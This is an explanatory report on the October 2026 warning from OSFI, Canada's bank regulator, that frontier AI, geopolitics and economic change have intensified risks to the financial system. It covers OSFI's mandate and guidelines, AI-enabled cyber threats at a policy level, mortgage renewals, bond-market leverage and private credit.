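# OSFI's October 2026 warning on AI and risks to Canada's financial system

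## What OSFI is and how it warns about risk

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) is the Canadian federal agency that regulates and supervises banks, insurance companies, and trust and loan companies. Twice a year it publishes a report on the risks those companies face. The report of 8 October 2026 concentrated on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. OSFI said that risk in the country's financial system had intensified because of geopolitical uncertainty, economic change and rapid advances in technology, according to The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026).

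### The agency and its mandate

The federal government established OSFI as an independent agency in 1987 (OSFI, 2009). OSFI says it now supervises more than 400 financial institutions and 1,200 pension plans. The institutions include every bank operating in Canada, the branches of foreign banks, federal trust and loan companies, life insurers, property and casualty insurers, and fraternal benefit societies (member-based organisations that provide insurance). The pension plans are private plans in federally regulated industries such as banking, telecommunications and transportation.

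That list leaves out much of Canadian finance. Provinces supervise most credit unions and the securities business, and no regulator supervises hedge funds and private lenders the way OSFI supervises banks. OSFI learns about those firms mainly through the banks and insurers that deal with them. Likewise, OSFI supervises a bank that rents computing power or an AI model, but not the company that supplies it.

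Regulators call this oversight prudential, meaning that its main concern is whether an institution can absorb losses and pay what it owes to depositors, policyholders and other creditors. OSFI's mandate has four parts. It must ensure that institutions and pension plans stay in sound financial condition, and that institutions protect themselves against threats to their integrity and security, including foreign interference. When problems appear, it must act early and require that they be fixed without delay. It must also monitor risks and promote good risk management. A cyber attack can fall under several of these parts, since it can stop even a bank with plenty of capital from operating. OSFI does not run the institutions. Their fees fund its work, and it reports to Parliament through the Minister of Finance.

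Besides safety, Parliament tells OSFI to have due regard to the need for institutions to compete and take reasonable risks. The Superintendent, Peter Routledge, stressed this in OSFI's *Speech from the Superintendent at the Global Risk Institute Summit 2025* (2025). He went further in a November 2026 interview, reported in McIntyre's *Peter Routledge thinks Canada’s financial system can handle more failure* (2026), saying, "The system is tough enough to take a punch." He said Canada could handle bank failures as long as they were "rare and inexpansive", and that too much emphasis on stability would stop the industry from innovating. A budget bill at first reading, Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1*, would amend OSFI's founding statute on competition. When OSFI (2026) published a new statement of its own risk appetite on 8 December, it kept financial resilience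 as the primary objective and put competition and growth second.

Within about a month, OSFI warned that risk had intensified and said it would tolerate more of it. The two positions can be reconciled. Routledge is willing to let a lender fail if it loses to its competitors, but nothing in his remarks suggests he is more willing to tolerate an attack on software that many banks share, which would have widespread effects.

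### The other federal bodies

OSFI shares federal oversight of financial institutions with four other bodies. It meets them every quarter in the Financial Institutions Supervisory Committee to exchange information about the institutions OSFI supervises.

The Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, sets interest rates and studies the financial system as a whole, including the households and businesses that borrow from it. Its May *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that households and businesses were stable and banks were better able to absorb shocks, but that vulnerabilities had grown in some parts of the system. The Bank also supervises payment service providers, which are firms that move money but aren't necessarily banks. It has begun to use its enforcement powers over them, as the law firm Bennett Jones describes in *Bank Of Canada Publishes First RPAA Enforcement Decisions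 Against Payment Service Providers* (2026).

The Department of Finance develops the legislation and drafts regulations under it. In June 2026, for instance, it released proposed rules for open banking, which lets customers have their bank share their data with other firms. *Canada Advances Consumer-Driven Banking Framework with Proposed Regulations* (Taylor, Flynn and Grant, 2026) calls the rules the first detailed look at what taking part will require. The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada deals with how banks treat their customers. A bank chatbot that misleads people about a fee is mostly the consumer agency's responsibility, while one that gives an intruder a way into the bank's network is OSFI's. The Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation insures deposits and steps in when a member bank fails.

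### A spring outlook and a fall update

OSFI's risk reports follow its financial year, which begins on 1 April. It publishes the main report, the Annual Risk Outlook, in spring and a shorter update in October. OSFI (2026) dated the latest annual edition 14 April. OSFI already followed this cycle in 2023, when it issued an update on 12 October on how risks had changed since spring (OSFI, 2023). In its news release on the 2026 edition, OSFI (2026) called the update the Semi-Annual Risk Outlook and described the same purpose for it.

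The 2026–2027 edition of OSFI's outlook lists its top risks in order of importance and describes OSFI's response to each. Two annexes cover the guidance OSFI intends to publish and the work its supervisors will do in each industry. That spring, OSFI placed AI among the "other risks", below the three it ranked highest.

For technology and cyber risk, OSFI promised intelligence-led resilience testing, in which testers imitate the methods of known attackers, as well as targeted reviews and monitoring of serious incidents that institutions report. It also planned a fourth round of data collection on outside suppliers. Supervisors would look at how the most systemically important banks govern their use of cloud computing and how selected insurers oversee AI. They would also question some property and casualty insurers about the cyber insurance they sell.

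A bank can learn from the outlook where examiners are likely to look and what they will ask for, but the outlook imposes no new duties. OSFI says it considers the risk environment, its own appetite for risk and the limited resources of its front-line teams when choosing its work, so the risks in the outlook are those it has decided to focus on. The outlook still influences banks, particularly those that would rather fix a weakness before an examiner finds it.

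### What binds an institution and what does not

The strongest instrument is law. The Bank Act, the Insurance Companies Act and the Trust and Loan Companies Act govern what institutions may do, and OSFI's own statute gives the Superintendent powers over those institutions. Only Parliament can change these acts, but OSFI interprets them and approves certain transactions, such as mergers.

Next come capital requirements, which put a number on a legal duty. The Bank Act obliges a bank to maintain adequate capital, and OSFI decides how much is adequate. The usual measure is a ratio:

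core capital ratio = core capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Core capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profit, the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses without anyone going unpaid. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. In October 2025, the six largest banks' core capital averaged 13.7% of risk-weighted assets, against a minimum of 11.5%, according to OSFI's *Opening Remarks* (2025) to a Senate committee. For every $100 of risk-weighted assets, they had $13.70 of core capital and could lose $2.20 before falling below the minimum. OSFI estimated that banks could use this room to extend nearly $1 trillion in further credit. It has since lowered one component of the requirement, the Domestic Stability Buffer, from 3.5% to 3%. Capital is a good defence against bad loans but a much weaker one against an outage, because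 money cannot restart a payment system. OSFI relies on guidelines to address the risk of outages.

OSFI's guidelines set out its long-term expectations, usually after it has consulted the industry. According to OSFI's *Guidelines and regulatory notices*, they are "not legally binding, but still carry weight". Most state principles and let institutions decide how to meet them. Supervisors use guidelines to judge whether an institution is managing its risks properly, and may scrutinize it more closely if it ignores one.

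OSFI can go well beyond scrutiny when an institution departs from a guideline. Supervisors record the weakness, recommend a repair and follow up until the institution has made it. OSFI writes in its spring outlook that when mortgage lenders fall short of its underwriting guideline, "we implement supervisory consequences". It can require corrective action. In serious cases, the Superintendent can ask for a written agreement to fix the problem or issue a formal direction. Departing from a guideline is not in itself an offence, but an institution that defies a direction breaks a legal obligation. In the most extreme cases, the Superintendent can take control of a failing bank. OSFI has also proposed making senior leaders more directly accountable, after studying similar schemes in the United Kingdom and Australia, Investment Executive reported.

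A bulletin is weaker still. The most relevant example here is OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, issued in April 2026. Its lists of security measures all begin with "Institutions can consider", and OSFI describes them as sound practices that complement existing expectations. The bulletin's firmer language rests on principles already in OSFI's guidelines, as when OSFI writes that it expects institutions to have governance that deals adequately with emerging threats. A bank that decides against a suggested measure, such as a login method that resists phishing, has not broken a rule by doing so, but an examiner can still ask what the bank does instead and whether that is good enough under the guideline. For a bank's security chief, the difference between a bulletin and a guideline is therefore probably smaller in practice than the wide formal gap between them.

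OSFI issued its frontier AI warning as a bulletin, which placed no new obligations on institutions. It could have used a stronger option, a regulatory notice, which is a temporary document that sets clear expectations quickly and without consultation. OSFI's own example of when to use one is a cybersecurity threat. It may have chosen a bulletin because it regards frontier AI as a lasting change in the threat and "not a discrete or time-limited event", which makes a temporary notice poorly suited.

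### Guidelines B-13, B-10 and E-21

Because the bulletins borrow their force, the guidelines behind them matter more than their dull names suggest. OSFI leans on three in particular.

**B-13, Technology and Cyber Risk Management** (July 2022), covers how an institution governs its technology, keeps it running and defends it from attack. The April bulletin cites this guideline most often, for the duties to find and reduce weaknesses promptly and to detect and respond to intrusions. In February 2024 OSFI clarified how B-13 and B-10 apply to the Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers, as the consultancy Botsford Associates' *Overview of Amendments to Guidelines B-10 and B-13* explains.

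**B-10, Third-Party Risk Management**, deals with the risk that an outside supplier fails, suffers a breach or otherwise harms the institution that depends on it. A bank that hands a task to a cloud company remains answerable to OSFI for the result. The bulletin refers to B-10's principle on whether suppliers can keep operating through a disruption, which is hard for a bank to check when the supplier is far larger.

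**E-21, Operational Risk Management and Resilience** (August 2024), assumes that some disruptions will happen anyway. Operational resilience is the ability to keep critical services going through them, so an institution has to know which services those are, what they depend on and how much interruption it can tolerate. Insurance Portal's *superintendent publishes two draft guidelines for comment* reported new expectations in the draft on business continuity, crisis management, change management and data risk. The resilience expectations took effect on 1 September 2026, five weeks before the fall update, so there has been little time to see how well institutions meet them.

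A further guideline, E-23, concerns the models that institutions themselves use, AI included.

### Frontier AI, agents and software flaws

A general-purpose AI model is a program trained on very large amounts of text and other data that can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, analysing accounts or writing software. "Frontier" models are the most advanced of these at a given time, so the systems the term covers can change within months. OSFI's example in April 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic.

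An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task with software tools and limited human direction. A chatbot asked about a weakness in a program explains it, while an agent with access to a computer can search the program for weaknesses, write code to test one, run the code, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary. A bank's security staff can use an agent this way, and so can someone trying to steal from the bank.

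In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, an exploit is the means of using it, and a patch is the repair. Defenders have always relied on some delay between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit, and many organisations still install patches on a fixed schedule that assumes this delay will last. OSFI's April bulletin warns that frontier AI shortens it. A model that finds flaws and writes exploits "at machine speed" can also chain them, combining several small weaknesses into one serious break-in. Banks can respond by patching faster, but each hurried change to a working system could cause an outage.

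## The October 2026 risk outlook

OSFI announced its Semi-Annual Risk Outlook on the morning of 8 October 2026, in a news release titled "OSFI releases fall risk update focused on frontier AI". The Canadian Press published a story little more than an hour later. The update covers changes in the roughly six months since the April outlook.

### Three forces and four kinds of risk

Geopolitical uncertainty, economic change and technology are driving the rise in risk. Trade disputes and a weak housing market account for much of the first two. On technology, the report discussed how frontier AI can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, according to The Canadian Press.

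"Amplify" means that AI makes familiar risks more likely or worse. One is cyber risk, the risk of loss from an attack on a bank's computers or data. OSFI had already written in April that reported incidents showed attackers using AI-enabled tools, which let them work faster and on a larger scale. Technology risk also includes unintended failures, such as a faulty update that takes down online banking. A bank that connects AI to its older systems adds places where something can break.

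Third-party risk grows when many banks rent AI or computing power from the same few companies. OSFI warned in the October 2024 update to its *Annual Risk Outlook* that, because some suppliers are dominant, one incident could hit several institutions at once. Reputational risk, the risk that customers and investors lose trust, usually follows another failure. It matters more to a bank than to most businesses because depositors who lose confidence can withdraw their money.

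A single event could involve all four risks on OSFI's list. For example, an attacker could use AI to find a flaw in a supplier's software. The banks that use the software might then rush to repair it, one repair could cause an outage, and customers could start to wonder whether their money is safe. The number of risks on the list therefore doesn't measure how much danger there is.

OSFI wants institutions to strengthen their governance, controls and testing as AI capabilities advance. Governance covers who decides how a bank uses AI and who answers for the result. Controls are practical limits, such as which systems an AI agent can open, and testing checks that those limits work before an attacker tries to get past them. OSFI's April bulletin on frontier AI gave similar advice in more detail. Like the spring outlook, the fall update imposes no new duties, but Chouiekh (2026), in *Canada's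 banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*, reported on 7 October that OSFI was considering minimum standards for banks.

Routledge said that resilience is a competitive advantage as AI capabilities advance, and that institutions that use AI responsibly while managing their cyber, technology and third-party risks will be well placed to thrive. He made a similar point a year earlier, when OSFI quoted him calling resilience "a strategic advantage" that could support growth in the Canadian economy. In 2025 he seems to have meant the strength that OSFI had built into the whole system over 15 years, whereas in 2026 he was describing an advantage for individual firms.

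The 2026 version is harder to defend. Customers can't see how well a bank would withstand an attack until one happens, so a bank that spends heavily on backup systems may just have higher costs than its rivals for years. Even a well-prepared bank can stop working if a supplier it shares with other banks fails. And if resilience reliably paid for itself, OSFI would have less need to ask for it. Routledge has a better case over the long run, since a bank can permanently lose customers after one bad outage, but his remark is most useful as encouragement to boards.

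### What "intensified" can mean

The Canadian Press opened its story by reporting that technological advances have intensified risk in the financial system, which makes technology a cause of risks such as theft and outages. In the headline, it wrote that "AI risks" have intensified, treating AI as a separate risk with its own level.

According to OSFI, even a bank that uses no AI faces more risk, because attackers and suppliers use it. A director who has seen only the headline might miss this and feel relieved that the bank uses few AI tools. Headlines had exaggerated OSFI's meaning before. When the agency singled out AI in October 2024, the mortgage trade magazine MPA ran the headline "AI and cybercrime now top risks to Canadian banks", although OSFI had left its four top risks unchanged that month and AI was not one of them.

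The Canadian Press reported no figure, probability or threshold to support the warning that AI has "intensified" risk. OSFI's April outlook gives several figures on housing, including that 52% of mortgages are due for renewal by the end of 2027, but none on AI. The October 2024 update and the March 2025 outlook give none on AI either. Banks face consequences if they fall below a minimum capital ratio, but the AI warning, as reported, gives institutions no comparable threshold to measure themselves against.

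Without a number, the word can refer to quite different changes. A common way to put a value on a risk is:

expected yearly loss = chance of the event in a year × loss if it happens

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has a 2% chance each year of an outage that would cost it $500 million, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. If AI doubles either the chance of an outage or the damage from one, the expected loss rises to $20 million. The bank would want to respond differently in each case, because repairing software faster lowers the chance of a break-in, while better backups reduce the damage from one.

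Risk to the whole system can also rise while each bank's own risk stays the same. Suppose six banks each have that 2% chance of an outage in a given year. If their outages are independent, the chance that all six have one in the same year is 0.02 to the sixth power, or about one in 16 billion. If all six depend on one supplier and fail only when it fails, the chance that they all fail at once is 2%. Each bank's expected loss is the same in both cases. OSFI was describing risk in the financial system, so it may also have had this kind of change in mind.

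Judging by OSFI's earlier reports, "intensified" most likely means "more probable". In April it wrote that the risks which can seriously harm institutions don't change dramatically from year to year, but that the probability of their materializing does. In March 2025 it had similarly written that elevated threats were more likely to set off a scenario in which its main risks would materialize. OSFI did not say in those reports how much more probable the risks were.

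The April outlook suggests that OSFI measures risk after accounting for defences. Integrity and security risk, which covers threats such as money laundering and foreign interference, topped the list in 2025 but fell out of the top three in 2026. OSFI wrote that institutions were still targets, but that its work and theirs was helping to reduce the potential impact. By that standard, risk stays level if defences improve as quickly as attackers' capabilities, so saying that AI has intensified risk implies that the banks' defences have fallen behind.

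The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, regularly surveys financial firms on what they see as the main risks to the financial system. Radmore, in *BoE publishes systemic risk survey results*, notes that in the first half of 2026 a growing number of respondents called AI-related risk challenging to manage. The survey measures concern and may only show that respondents read the same news, but readers can compare its results from one round to the next.

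The incident reports and supplier data OSFI already collects are probably better evidence than a survey. A yearly count of incidents in which attackers used AI would make "intensified" more specific, although a bank often can't tell what tools an intruder had. OSFI has fair reasons for not attaching a probability to its warning. Severe attacks on large banks are rare, past frequency is a poor guide when the technology changes within months, and a made-up percentage would be worse than none. OSFI's duty to act early also means acting before the statistics are in. But without a probability, nobody can later check whether OSFI was right.

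### AI in OSFI's outlooks since 2024

AI's position in OSFI's reports has changed considerably. In May 2024, it was not among the four top risks. In October 2024, OSFI announced that two further risks, those to operational resilience and those related to AI, "have intensified". It classed both as parts of integrity and security risk.

| Report | What OSFI put first | Where AI stood |
|---|---|---|
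| May 2024, annual | Mortgages, business credit, funding and liquidity, integrity and security | Outside the four top risks |
| October 2024, update | Operational resilience and AI | One of two risks that had intensified |
| March 2025, annual | Integrity and security, business credit, funding and liquidity, mortgages | Part of the discussion of integrity and security |
| October 2025, update | Tariffs and housing | Absent from the news release |
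| April 2026, annual | Mortgages, non-bank lenders, funding and liquidity | Among "other risks" |
| October 2026, update | Frontier AI | Main subject |

In March 2025, AI arguably had more of OSFI's attention than it did a year later, although it had no heading or rank of its own. OSFI discussed it under integrity and security, which it had just moved from the end of the list to the top. It expected money laundering, fraud and cyber attacks to accelerate, partly because of advances in AI. It also wrote that its focus on AI had increased, and it was working on it with the Department of Finance, the consumer agency and FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency.

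By October 2025, trade was the pressing concern. In its release for that update, OSFI discussed tariffs and strains in the housing market, judged that institutions were resilient enough to absorb them, and did not mention AI. In April 2026, AI returned among the "other risks", along with business credit, cyber and technology, third-party, and integrity and security risk. OSFI planned mostly to learn more about how institutions use AI and to keep assessing its effects on fraud, cyber and other risks. It led its April announcement with the return of non-bank lenders.

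OSFI's language changed much less than the ranking did. In October 2024, OSFI wrote that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could "transform and amplify existing risks". Its examples included cyber, third-party and reputational risk, three of the four in the 2026 update, and technology risk appeared elsewhere in the same document. OSFI wrote in March 2025 that AI had "the potential to amplify existing risks", and in April 2026 that its adoption "amplifies existing risks". The central idea of the October 2026 update was therefore at least two years old, as was the verb "intensified". OSFI used that verb for AI-related risk in 2024 and for technology's effect on risk in 2026, but the wording doesn't show which increase was larger or what happened in the year between.

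The emphasis seems new. The 2024 list also included money laundering, biased decisions, privacy and errors in banks' own models, which are largely problems that come with using AI. The four risks in the 2026 update are closer to the risks of someone else using AI against a bank or its suppliers. The selection may partly reflect the limited space in a short news story, but it fits the shift in focus from generative AI in general to frontier models.

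### A growing danger or a yearly theme

OSFI may have published its October 2026 update as a matter of routine rather than because risks had changed substantially. It said in its 2024 and 2025 releases that it may publish a fall update if risks "substantially evolve", and it has published one every October from 2023 to 2026. Either risks evolved substantially in all four years, or the threshold for publishing is low. The Canadian Press called the 2026 edition a "regular update".

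Each of the last three updates also covers one or two subjects that OSFI considers to have worsened since spring. Updates in this format will always include something that has intensified, whatever the overall level of risk. The fact that OSFI issued a warning in October 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the system was in more danger than in October 2025.

OSFI's choice of AI as the subject is better evidence. In 2025 it chose tariffs during a trade dispute. A regulator that was just rotating its themes would have little reason to return to AI after two years, particularly when it could have used non-bank lenders, a topic from the spring. Something presumably made AI stand out between April and October.

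*Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026) reported in July that OSFI had warned the country's largest institutions about Claude Mythos and similar models. A summary on the Chinese financial portal 中财网, *加拿大监管警告：Mythos AI大幅压缩银行漏洞修复窗口* (2026), dates the warning email to 29 April, fifteen days after OSFI listed AI under "other risks" in its annual outlook. The outlook takes time to prepare, and its newest mortgage figures are from January, so the April ranking probably reflects what OSFI knew in the winter.

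Authorities abroad raised similar concerns. On 25 June, the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning on frontier AI and cyber risk (ESRB, *Alerte du Comité européen du risque systémique*, 2026). In September, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published a paper on cyber threats. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) calls frontier models a "game changer" for these threats and argues that, unlike earlier models, they can find critical flaws, write working exploits and carry out multi-step operations on their own, which reduces the skill, time and money an attacker needs.

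Yong's argument is the most useful of these because it identifies what changed. In 2024 OSFI was worried about tools that made fraud and other crimes easier for people to commit. A model that can carry out much of an intrusion by itself is a different risk, although OSFI uses the word "amplify" for both. Yong also points out that defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws and respond to incidents faster. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is unclear, and the answer may differ between a large bank with its own security engineers and a small insurer without any.

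Concern about AI kept spreading after OSFI's update. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with regulators' efforts to contain growing AI risks. In November, a US Federal Reserve report listed AI as the leading concern for financial stability, according to Business AM's *L'IA est désormais la principale source de préoccupation* (2026). That concern may differ from OSFI's, since Business AM also mentions market volatility, and a fall in the price of AI companies is a separate problem from an AI model that breaks into banks. OSFI's April outlook touched on the market problem when it mentioned investors' doubts about technology firms that borrow to build AI.

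The many warnings issued within a few months are weaker evidence of the risk than their number suggests, because regulators talk to each other constantly and several of the warnings respond to the same few systems. OSFI wrote in its April bulletin that it regularly engages with partners abroad on frontier models. If one regulator has overestimated what those systems can do against a well-defended bank, the others probably have too. Tests of the models and records of real attacks would be stronger evidence than another warning.

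On balance, OSFI issued a warning in October because its update was scheduled for then, and the warning was about AI because of events since April. The danger from AI very likely grew over those six months, but OSFI's update doesn't establish by how much, or whether AI is now a greater risk than mortgages and the other risks that ranked above it in spring.

The next annual outlook, due in spring 2027, should help show where OSFI ranks AI among its risks. So far, the risks OSFI has stressed in the fall have been a fair guide to what it ranks first the following spring. It stressed parts of integrity and security risk in October 2024, and that category moved from last to first in March 2025. It stressed housing in October 2025, and mortgages moved from last to first in April 2026. Two cases are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, AI or cyber risk will be at or near the top in 2027. If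 AI is back among the "other risks", the sceptic's reading of October 2026 will look much stronger.

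## The geopolitical and economic risks

Geopolitical uncertainty and economic change, two of the three forces behind OSFI's October warning, would worry a bank regulator even without frontier AI models. They can hurt banks by causing borrowers to lose their jobs and stop repaying their loans. They can also hurt banks through the bond market, where a sudden rise in interest rates can force investors to sell and make it harder for banks to raise money.

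There were many possible triggers in 2026. US tariffs were hurting several Canadian industries, the future of Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico was uncertain, and war in the Middle East had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil shipments. Even so, the Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report 2026* found in May that most Canadian trade with the United States remained free of tariffs, and that unemployment had stayed between about 6.5% and 7% for a year.

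### From a lost job to a bank's loss

A tariff usually affects a bank through its customers. An exporter loses orders and lays off staff, and some of them fall behind on their loans. The bank sets money aside for the losses it expects, which lowers its profit. Losses reduce its capital only if they exceed both the money set aside and its current earnings.

Financial strain often stops short of mortgage default, because people use up their savings first and tend to keep paying the mortgage after they stop paying other debts. In April 2026, about 1.3% of mortgage holders were more than 60 days late on at least one debt, compared with 2.5% of borrowers without a mortgage. Banks had also set aside about 30% more money for losses, as a share of their lending, than three years earlier.

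The Bank of Canada used a hypothetical scenario to test how these risks could affect the large banks. In it, oil stays around US$100 a barrel for at least three years, and financial markets come under stress comparable to past crises such as 2008–09. Unemployment rises to around 10%, house prices fall by about 25%, and mortgage arrears reach their highest level in decades. The large banks lose slightly more than 1% of their loans, which is worse than in the 2008–09 crisis. The money they had set aside for bad loans and part of their earnings cover the losses, so their regulatory capital doesn't fall.

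That is reassuring about job losses and bad loans, but less so about market panics, because the Bank did not model investors all rushing to sell at once. It also warned that banks might lend less in such a scenario, which would hurt the economy even if every large bank survived.

### Mortgage renewals

Canadian homeowners typically take about 25 years to repay a mortgage but agree to an interest rate for only five years or less, then renew at the rates available at the time. In its April outlook, OSFI counted 3.1 million mortgages, 52% of the total, due to renew by the end of 2027. Of these, 1.3 million, or 22% of all mortgages, were renewing for the first time since borrowers took them out at the low rates of 2021 and 2022. OSFI expected this group to face significantly higher payments.

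The group includes variable-rate mortgages with fixed payments. When rates rise, the monthly payment stays the same but more of it goes to interest, so the borrower repays the debt more slowly and may have to catch up at renewal. OSFI considers these mortgages riskier than others. They are popular again, making up 36% of new and renewed mortgages in December 2025, close to the high of 41% in March 2022.

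Falling house prices make renewal harder. A buyer who paid $1 million in 2022 with a $200,000 down payment might since have reduced the $800,000 loan to $670,000. If the house is now worth $800,000, the owner's equity is $130,000, less than the original $200,000 despite years of payments. The loan is also 84% of the house's value, and refinancing is difficult above 80%, so the owner has fewer ways to lower the monthly payment.

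Punwasi's *Bank of Canada and OSFI Warn 2027 Renewals Face a Rare Equity* (2026) describes a November paper in which staff at the two agencies estimated that about a quarter of borrowers renewing in 2027, and half of those in Toronto, will own less of their home than when they took out the loan. The staff also updated estimates that the Bank of Canada made in May. In the table, "stretched" borrowers owe more than 80% of the home's value and would still spend too much of their income on debt payments if they spread the loan over 25 years.

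| Estimate | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment increase on five-year, fixed-payment mortgages renewing by mid-2027 | About 15% | Almost 20% |
| Stretched borrowers among 2027 renewals, Canada | 4% | 4.7% |
| Stretched borrowers among 2027 renewals, Toronto area | 9% | 10% |
| Canada, if house prices fall another 10% | 7% | 7.4% |
| Toronto area, if house prices fall another 10% | 12% | 13.5% |

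Every estimate worsened in six months, most slightly. The November figures may already be too low because they assume that house prices stay flat from July 2026 and that interest rates follow market expectations from late September. Punwasi notes that prices have since fallen further and rate forecasts have risen. If prices fell 20% and rates were one percentage point higher than assumed, 13.9% of renewing borrowers across Canada would be stretched.

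Stretched borrowers won't necessarily default. Those who have kept up their payments can still renew with their existing lender, although they have little power to bargain over the rate. TD Economics' *Read the Fine Print* emphasized this, arguing that the problem was refinancing and that the worst of the renewal shock was over nationally. In August, a survey in The Canadian Press' *Homeowners managing higher mortgage payments despite concerns* (2026) supported this view.

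By November, TD's economists had raised their forecast of the payment burden on homeowners in 2027, according to *Ontario Mortgage Arrears Near Crisis Peak at 0.34%* (Nightingale, 2026). Ontario's arrears rate was 0.34% in August, close to its 2008–09 peak. That is still only about one mortgage in 300, so the upward trend is more worrying than the rate itself.

Condominiums in Toronto and Vancouver are under the most strain. OSFI wrote in April that sales had fallen to levels not seen since the 1990s, leaving far more units than buyers. Many people agreed to buy their units years before builders finished them, and the units are now worth less than the agreed price. Someone who agreed to pay $700,000 and planned to borrow 80% expected a loan of $560,000. If the bank values the finished unit at $560,000, it will lend only $448,000 on the same terms, and the buyer has to find another $112,000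 in cash. Buyers who can't may fail to close, which leaves the builder with an unsold unit and its own loan to repay. Banks can therefore lose money on both mortgages and construction loans.

OSFI expected more arrears and defaults over the next two years, but did not expect them to materially damage capital at "the vast majority of lenders". It saw more trouble at smaller lenders that specialise in self-employed borrowers, especially in Toronto and Vancouver. A small lender with most of its loans in Toronto condos can't offset a bad year there with profits from elsewhere, as a large bank can.

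### Bond yields, hedge funds and private lenders

A bond's yield is the return that a buyer earns at its current price, so when yields rise, the price of existing bonds falls. A rough rule for small changes is:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield (in percentage points)

Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. A ten-year government bond has a duration of around 8, so if its yield rises by a quarter of a percentage point, its price falls by about 2%.

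A hedge fund that borrowed to buy bonds may not be able to wait for the price to recover, as an investor who paid cash can. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that often trade with borrowed money, and many get it through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, the fund sells a bond and promises to buy it back shortly afterwards at a set price, which makes the deal a short-term loan secured by the bond. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of ten-year bonds with $2 million of its own money and $98 million from repos. A 2% fall in price wipes out the fund's own $2 million. Long before that, its lenders demand more cash or collateral, known as a margin call. If the fund has to sell bonds to raise the cash, prices fall further and other funds get margin calls too.

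Many funds hedge their bonds with futures contracts, so they lose much less from an ordinary rise in yields. They get into difficulty when the prices of the bonds and the futures move apart, or when lenders won't renew their repos.

Hedge funds now account for over 40% of purchases at Canadian government bond auctions. Repo borrowing by hedge funds, pension funds and other asset managers has roughly doubled in five years, to around $300 billion. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, warned that a hurried exit by hedge funds could turn the next market shock into a systemic one, according to Wealth Professional's *Macklem warns hedge fund leverage could rattle Canada’s bond market*. At the start of the war in the Middle East, some global hedge funds quickly cut their borrowing and sold government bonds, which made trading difficult for a short time before it recovered. This mild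 episode shows that such exits can disrupt the market, but not how the market would cope with a larger shock.

Banks lend to the funds, so if a fund fails, they may be left holding its bonds while prices fall. They also keep government bonds as a reserve to sell in an emergency, and the same fall makes that reserve worth less. Banks borrow from investors as well as depositors, partly in foreign currencies, and those investors may demand higher rates or refuse to lend. In April, OSFI wrote that "under severe stress, liquidity is the most acute driver of failure". Liquidity here means having enough cash to pay what falls due, and a bank can run out of cash even if it holds good loans and plenty of capital.

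In May, the Bank of Canada reported that large banks were paying an unusually small premium over the government's borrowing costs, so funding was not yet a problem. By mid-October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was warning of a "disorderly" rise in bond yields, according to Global News' *IMF warns about major economic risks* (2026), published within a week of OSFI's update. Yields had been rising for months amid risks from the war with Iran. Some US central bank officials had raised the possibility of a half-point interest rate increase in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

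Higher yields also affect housing, because Canadian lenders base five-year mortgage rates largely on the yield of five-year government bonds. A bond-market shock could therefore strain banks' funding and, at the same time, raise payments for people renewing their mortgages.

Private credit, in which investment funds and other non-bank lenders make loans directly to businesses on terms that outsiders rarely see, adds a slower risk. Lord (2026), in *Here’s why the Bank of Canada is worried*, put the exposure of Canadian investors and banks at half a trillion dollars. OSFI wrote in April that institutions' exposure to private capital firms and the companies they own had grown considerably. Banks lend to these firms and also compete with them for borrowers, which can tempt banks to accept riskier terms.

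Banks that lend to private credit funds have some protection, because the funds typically get 65% to 80% of their money from their own investors, who take losses before a bank does. If a fund has $100 of assets and $70 from investors, the assets would have to lose more than 70% of their value before the fund's lenders lost anything. But this calculation relies on the reported value of the assets, and loans that nobody trades are hard to value. The Bank of Canada judged Canada's direct risk manageable, but was more concerned that investors who couldn't see where the losses were might pull back from everyone.

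Some banks also rely on these firms for protection against loan losses. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps a group of loans but pays an outside investor to cover part of any losses, which lets the bank hold less capital. OSFI is concerned that investors may be less able to sell this protection in a downturn. Banks would then have to hold more capital against the same loans when capital was hardest to raise.

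### AI as an investment risk

Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and they may not earn enough from AI to justify the cost. In April, OSFI said doubts about this investment had contributed to recent market volatility, although Canadian institutions had continued to raise money without trouble.

The Bank of England estimated in November that the largest of these companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reports a wider count of AI-linked borrowing that exceeds $800 billion. Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve, said complex financing made it harder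 to tell who would bear the losses.

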